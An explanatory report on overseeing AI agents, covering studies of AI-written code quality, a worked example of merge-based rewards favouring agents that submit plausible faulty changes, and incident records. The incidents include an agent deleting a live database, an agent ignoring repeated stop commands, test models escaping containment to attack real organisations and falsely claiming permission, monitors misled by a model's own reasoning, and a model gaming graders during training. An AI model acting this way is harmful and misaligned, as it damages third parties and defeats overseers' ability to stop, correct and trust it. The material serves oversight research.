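A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, so it can show that a reviewer approved something harmful. In a study by He and colleagues, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests as output doubled, and individual developers' share of reverts did not rise when they started using AI. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

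It is weaker evidence that the new code was as good as the old. The share of pull requests that are reverts can fall even as the number of reverts rises. If a team goes from 2 reverts among 100 pull requests to 3 among 200, the share falls from 2% to 1.5%. At this company, AI use was associated with a 1.4-fold increase in reverts per developer and a 1.8-fold increase in all pull requests. In addition, He and colleagues counted reverts without tracing each one to the change it undid, so the figures can't show whether maintainers later undid AI-written changes more often than others.

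People are most likely to revert a change if it causes obvious trouble soon after the merge. If customers complain about the billing agent's repair a month later, other code may already depend on it, and undoing it would bring back the original fault. A programmer would probably write a new repair instead, so the agent's change would still count as a success when measured by reverts.

He and colleagues therefore looked at later bug fixes too. In the week after an AI-written change, the developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after another change. But the developer was 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature as well, which suggests that these developers were busier. The data didn't show which files each change affected, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix repaired the earlier change or something unrelated.

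### Merged code that later needed repair

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, could make that connection. They followed changes that five coding agents contributed to popular open-source projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. For each merged change, they looked for a bug fix within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether the fix repaired something the earlier change had introduced. A person checked 60 of the fixes the model had accepted and found that it was right about 54.

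About 4.5% of the agents' merged changes needed such a fix. Over a shared period, the figure was 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. These rates are minimums because they leave out slower repairs, repairs in other files and faults that nobody noticed.

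The faulty changes were hard to identify from the information available at the time of the merge. Overall, changes that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and received slightly fewer comments and reviews. But within a single project, changes with more review activity were more likely to need a fix, perhaps because difficult changes get more review and also need more fixes. The strongest predictor was the number of commits, the saved edits that make up a pull request. A change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

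A merged fix can also introduce new problems. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an automatic code checker to look for new problems in 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most were signs of code that would be hard to maintain, while bugs were less common but often severe. The study did not compare these fixes with fixes by humans.

For training, the mistakes that reviewers miss matter more than how agents compare with people. Even if agents make only as many mistakes as people do, rewarding them for merged changes also rewards every mistake that a reviewer misses.

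### If acceptance were the reward

A model trained on whether reviewers accept its pull requests would learn some useful habits. Reviewers close pull requests that fail tests, don't do what was asked or break the project's conventions, so training would discourage all of these. But it would cause problems on tasks the agent can't do.

Suppose merged pull requests earn 1 point and everything else earns 0. Reviewers merge all correct changes and miss 61% of silent defects, the same share as in *Looks Fine to Me*. One agent solves 70% of its tasks and admits failure on the rest. Another solves only 60% but always submits a change that looks finished:

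| | Admits failure | Always submits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes merged | 70% | 60% |
| Faulty changes merged | 0% | 40% × 0.61 = 24% |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Training would favour the agent that solves fewer tasks. To reverse this, reviewers would have to miss fewer than 25% of the silent defects. Subtracting a point for each closed pull request would also reverse it, by lowering the second agent's average to 0.69. But if that agent learned to make its defects slightly harder to spot, so that reviewers missed 63% instead of 61%, it would score higher again. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment gives some reason to expect this, because training made the programs harder to read and evaluators approved more of the wrong ones.

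The company in He and colleagues' study set a similar target for its human developers, who showed little sign of exploiting it. They could have split their work into smaller pull requests, for example, but their pull requests got larger. Employees have other reasons to write good code, though, such as protecting their reputation and knowing they may have to maintain it themselves. If merging were an agent's only reward, training would give it no such reasons.

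A merge is also an unreliable record of what a reviewer thought of the agent's work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. When an automated reviewer decides, the agent learns to satisfy that reviewer. When a person steps in, they may repair the code before merging it. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, only 54.1% of merged pull requests from four of the agents consisted entirely of commits identifiable as the agent's own. Simply rewarding merges would give the agent full credit for work that a person had to correct. Comparing the agent's version with the merged version would avoid this, and the person's edits could serve as demonstrations, much like their actions during a takeover.

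Closed pull requests are also ambiguous. Another study that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite found that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Maintainers may close one because somebody else has already solved the problem, so penalising every closure would discourage sound work. Acceptance also depends on the type of task. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports high merge rates for documentation and build settings and lower ones for changes that require more knowledge of the project. An agent choosing its own tasks would get more reward by sticking to the easy ones. Comparing several attempts at the same task would remove that advantage.

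Rewarding each edit when a user accepts it would tie the reward to a single action, but a user who accepts every edit without reading it would also reward the one that weakened the test.

A developer could instead delay the reward and withhold it from changes that soon need repair. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, waiting a week would catch about half of the repairs made within 30 days. The billing agent would still get the full reward, because the complaints about double charges take a month to arrive.

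## Which timing exposes misbehaviour

A reviewer who waits has more evidence to judge by, but the misbehaviour has more time to do harm. How long to wait depends on when the evidence first appears:

| Misbehaviour | Example | Earliest check that can reveal it | Can that check still prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single dangerous act | Deleting a live database | Reading the command before it runs | Yes, if the agent waits for approval |
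| A plausible but wrong step | Making up a price the agent could not find | Comparing the step with its source | Yes, until someone relies on the result |
| Harm built from innocent-looking steps | Copying customer records to a folder, then making the folder public | Reading the last step with the earlier ones in mind | Yes, if the last step has not run yet |
| A flaw that appears only in use | A repair that lets customers pay twice | A realistic test, or else the complaints | Only if the test comes before release |
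| A pattern across many runs | Describing loan applicants of one nationality more negatively | Comparing many logs | Only for later cases |

The billing agent's run belongs in two rows, because a reviewer could have recognised the weakened test at step 9, but the double charges appeared only in use. A reviewer who checks early has to spot the cause itself, while one who checks later can trace it back from the effect.

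A check that comes too late to prevent harm can still help train the next model, as long as a log records the step that caused the harm.

### No time to step in

Some actions finish before anyone can react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds during a routine task. The agent used an access token that was meant for managing domain names but could also delete data. A supervisor watching every step would have seen the deletion too late to stop it. Requiring approval before the command could have prevented it, and so could a token with fewer permissions.

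Wang and colleagues collected 695 such incidents from two public databases and identified 12 ways in which the interaction between people and AI systems had failed. They also separated incidents in which a person took part at each step (453) from those in which the system worked by itself between check-ins (242). Four of the 12 failures bear directly on timing:

| Failure | All incidents | Person involved at each step | System working by itself |
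|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later steps or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or take over, but failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Behaviour drifted over repeated use | 56 | 43 | 13 |

People had no timely chance to intervene in 22% of the incidents with more independent systems and in about 1% of the others. Wang and colleagues warn that the counts describe reported incidents, not how often each failure happens. One incident can also count under several failures, so the rows don't sum to the total. The first row is probably the most incomplete, because an error that nobody discovers can't be entered in a database.

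In one of the 60 cases, someone phrased a request to a financial firm's agent as routine administration, and the agent exported 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

Watching live doesn't help either if the agent doesn't stop when told to. A director of alignment at Meta saw an agent start to delete her emails in bulk and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

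Other faults in the collection gave a live supervisor little to react to. An app-building agent wrote an access check that blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. More than 170 applications went online with the fault, and one of them exposed the records of 18,697 users. Testing the check with one authorised and one unauthorised account would have revealed the fault before release. In another case, customers spent three weeks talking an agent that ran an office vending business into lower and lower prices and free goods, until the business went broke. A single discount could pass for good customer service, so a supervisor needed the accumulated accounts to see the problem.

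### What a check costs

Asking for approval before every action would catch more dangerous acts, but it would use up the time the agent is supposed to save. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat choosing when to check as a problem of minimising time. They first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Most checked the result, and if it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

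A check therefore has a fixed cost, and skipping it has an expected cost that depends on how often the agent goes wrong. Suppose the user checks after n steps. Let c be the time to confirm the result, d the time to inspect one step, r the time to redo one step, and p the chance that a step is right. If repeated steps always succeed, the expected time is

c + the sum, for m = 1 to n, of pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p) · [m·d + (n − m + 1)·r].

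Here m is the first wrong step. The factor pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p) is the chance that the first error happens at step m, and the bracketed term is the time to find the error and redo the work from step m on.

In a made-up example, a task has eight steps, each of which is right 90% of the time. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 20. If the user checks after four steps, there is a 10% chance that step 1 was wrong, which requires 5 seconds of inspection and 80 seconds of repeated work. There is a 9% chance that the first error was at step 2, which requires 10 seconds of inspection and 60 seconds of repeated work. Including first errors at steps 3 and 4, inspection and repeated work take an average of 22 seconds for each half of the task.

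| Checks | Time spent confirming | Expected time finding errors and redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 10 s | 69 s | 79 s |
| After every four steps | 20 s | 44 s | 64 s |
| After every two steps | 40 s | 29 s | 69 s |
| After every step | 80 s | 20 s | 100 s |

Two checks are best here. Zhou and colleagues' full model also allows repeated steps to fail again and lets the values differ from step to step. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the most efficient set of checkpoints.

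The researchers tested the schedules with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They planted errors copied from real agents, and each participant did every kind of task both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

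This is good evidence about time and preference, but weaker evidence about finding misconduct. The planted errors were honest mistakes, such as choosing the wrong ingredient, and the model assumes that a user who checks can tell whether the work so far is right. A user who checked the billing agent at step 30 and saw that all tests passed would have confirmed the result. Most participants agreed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors, but the experiment did not measure harm.

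The model also schedules fewer checks as an agent improves. If each step in the example were right 99% of the time, a single check at the end would take 19 seconds in total and two checks would take 25. Fewer checks make sense when the only harm from an error is the time spent redoing the work. For an agent that almost never makes a mistake but might delete a database when it does, the same calculation would remove the check that mattered most. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time. They suggest adding other factors, such as money and risk, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems.

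### Returning to a finished run

Many users would rather leave an agent to work and read its log later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent searched websites and filled in forms, and its log listed every action with explanations and screenshots.

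In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for young people and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct total. The agent also assumed the family lived outside the state, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

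Participants who came back to a run found it hard to follow again. The logs were long and repetitive, and one participant said it was difficult to go back after missing a point. The log could also be wrong. During a food order, it listed three items as added to the basket when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log.

The second study tried three shorter summaries of finished runs. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A plausible but wrong step is hard to spot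 when the overall plan is sensible.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged some runs with this display and others with the ordinary log:

| | Ordinary log | Redesigned display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
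| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The effect size is the difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. Participants found errors faster, but with so few people the data are also compatible with no time saved. The rise in confidence among people who had missed an error is the most worrying result, because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again. The size of that rise is also very uncertain.

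The checklist may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand but followed the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick for any requirement the log wrongly recorded as met. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. A reviewer with a finished log can see every recorded step but may not examine the one that matters.

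### Four break-ins that nobody noticed at the time

Some of the most serious cases of 2026 were discovered only when people read the records afterwards. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which the model must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. In some exercises, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Models then broke into real organisations' systems.

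Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how the discovery began. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic started to search its records on 23 July, covering 141,006 test runs, and found three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in a longer assessment:

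| Model | What it did | How Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and used a password or key leaked by a system that installed it | Search of old logs, 24 July |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted an account | The same search |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The same search |
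| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside system and read one person's data | In August, while staff collected logs for METR, an outside evaluator |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but the July search missed it by overlooking a set of logs from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automatic first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million records to Claude for closer review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reviewing afterwards can cover far more than a person could watch, but it misses incidents in any logs left out of the search.

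These incidents, unlike the nine-second deletion, left plenty of time to step in, because each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. By about action 70, Mythos 5 had settled on its plan to publish the package, but it didn't publish it until around action 1,400. In between, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and tried to obtain money to pay for one. Anyone reading along could have stopped it long before the package went online. The package repository's own security system removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

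On 28 July, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. This live signal let staff stop the harm, but they needed the logs to learn its extent. The later investigation found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool warned OpenAI on 27 June about suspicious activity by agents in a test. Staff on duty found that the agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the test could continue.

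### What a second reading changed

In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company largely took this at face value. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what they had written.

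The new findings came from experiments on the stored logs. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the information it had received during the run, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The researchers also restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan and made the signs of a real internet more obvious. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of restarts, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the test environment about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

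The July account described it as somewhat hopeful that the internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. But when researchers replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original run was probably lucky. A reviewer can't learn how often the model stops from a single log, because measuring that takes many runs from the same starting point.

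Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed the exercise included it. When researchers asked it at various points whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the permission, it admitted every time that it had none. A reviewer able to ask that second question during the run might have stopped the attack.

In other replays, researchers tested how long a live correction lasts by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A supervisor who gives one early warning and then stops watching may therefore achieve little.

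These findings come from Anthropic, which made the models, and language models did much of the grading. Anthropic points out that the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the exact percentages.

### A live check and a later one on the same runs

Anthropic also tested which of its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, built for Anthropic's coding product, checks each action before it runs. Another scans logs afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness.

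| Run | Actions the live monitor would have blocked | Would the later monitor have flagged the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes, because the model had written about the harm |

Each monitor would have largely missed a run that the other caught. The live monitor let most of the research model's actions through, perhaps because they looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. The later monitor accepted Mythos 5's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. The two monitors also had different instructions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but it suggests that using both would have been safer than relying on either.

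Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It reliably caught these incidents in tests, but Anthropic designed it with them in mind, so the tests are weak evidence that it would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

### Catching it in time to train on it

It also matters how early in training misbehaviour is noticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an odd habit that staff noticed in February while training an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It also added too many disclaimers in order to score well on a reward for honesty. The pattern across many runs showed that the model was trying to please a grader, though a single note could have passed for politeness. The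 company went back to a version from before the habit appeared, which lost three days of training, and changed the tasks that had taught it. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had detected reward hacking only late in training.

Detecting a fault does not ensure that it gets fixed. Automated monitors flagged some faulty training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Acting on a warning also carries a risk, since training a model against a detector can teach it to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop it.

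Mythos 5 shows how a fault can pass every check before release. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. One was trained on tasks that were impossible to complete properly and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other was not given these tasks, and its training also penalised unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Like the users who prefer a chatbot's answer before they have acted on it, the employees were judging how the model worked for them, not what it would do in a task with no honest solution.

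After the incidents, Anthropic continued training from an earlier point with more tasks of this kind. It then scored the resulting model for biased reasoning in simulated situations, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The model averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave the tasks out.

The incidents also became tests for later models. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right in these tests, so the results don't show how often they would take such actions on a real system.
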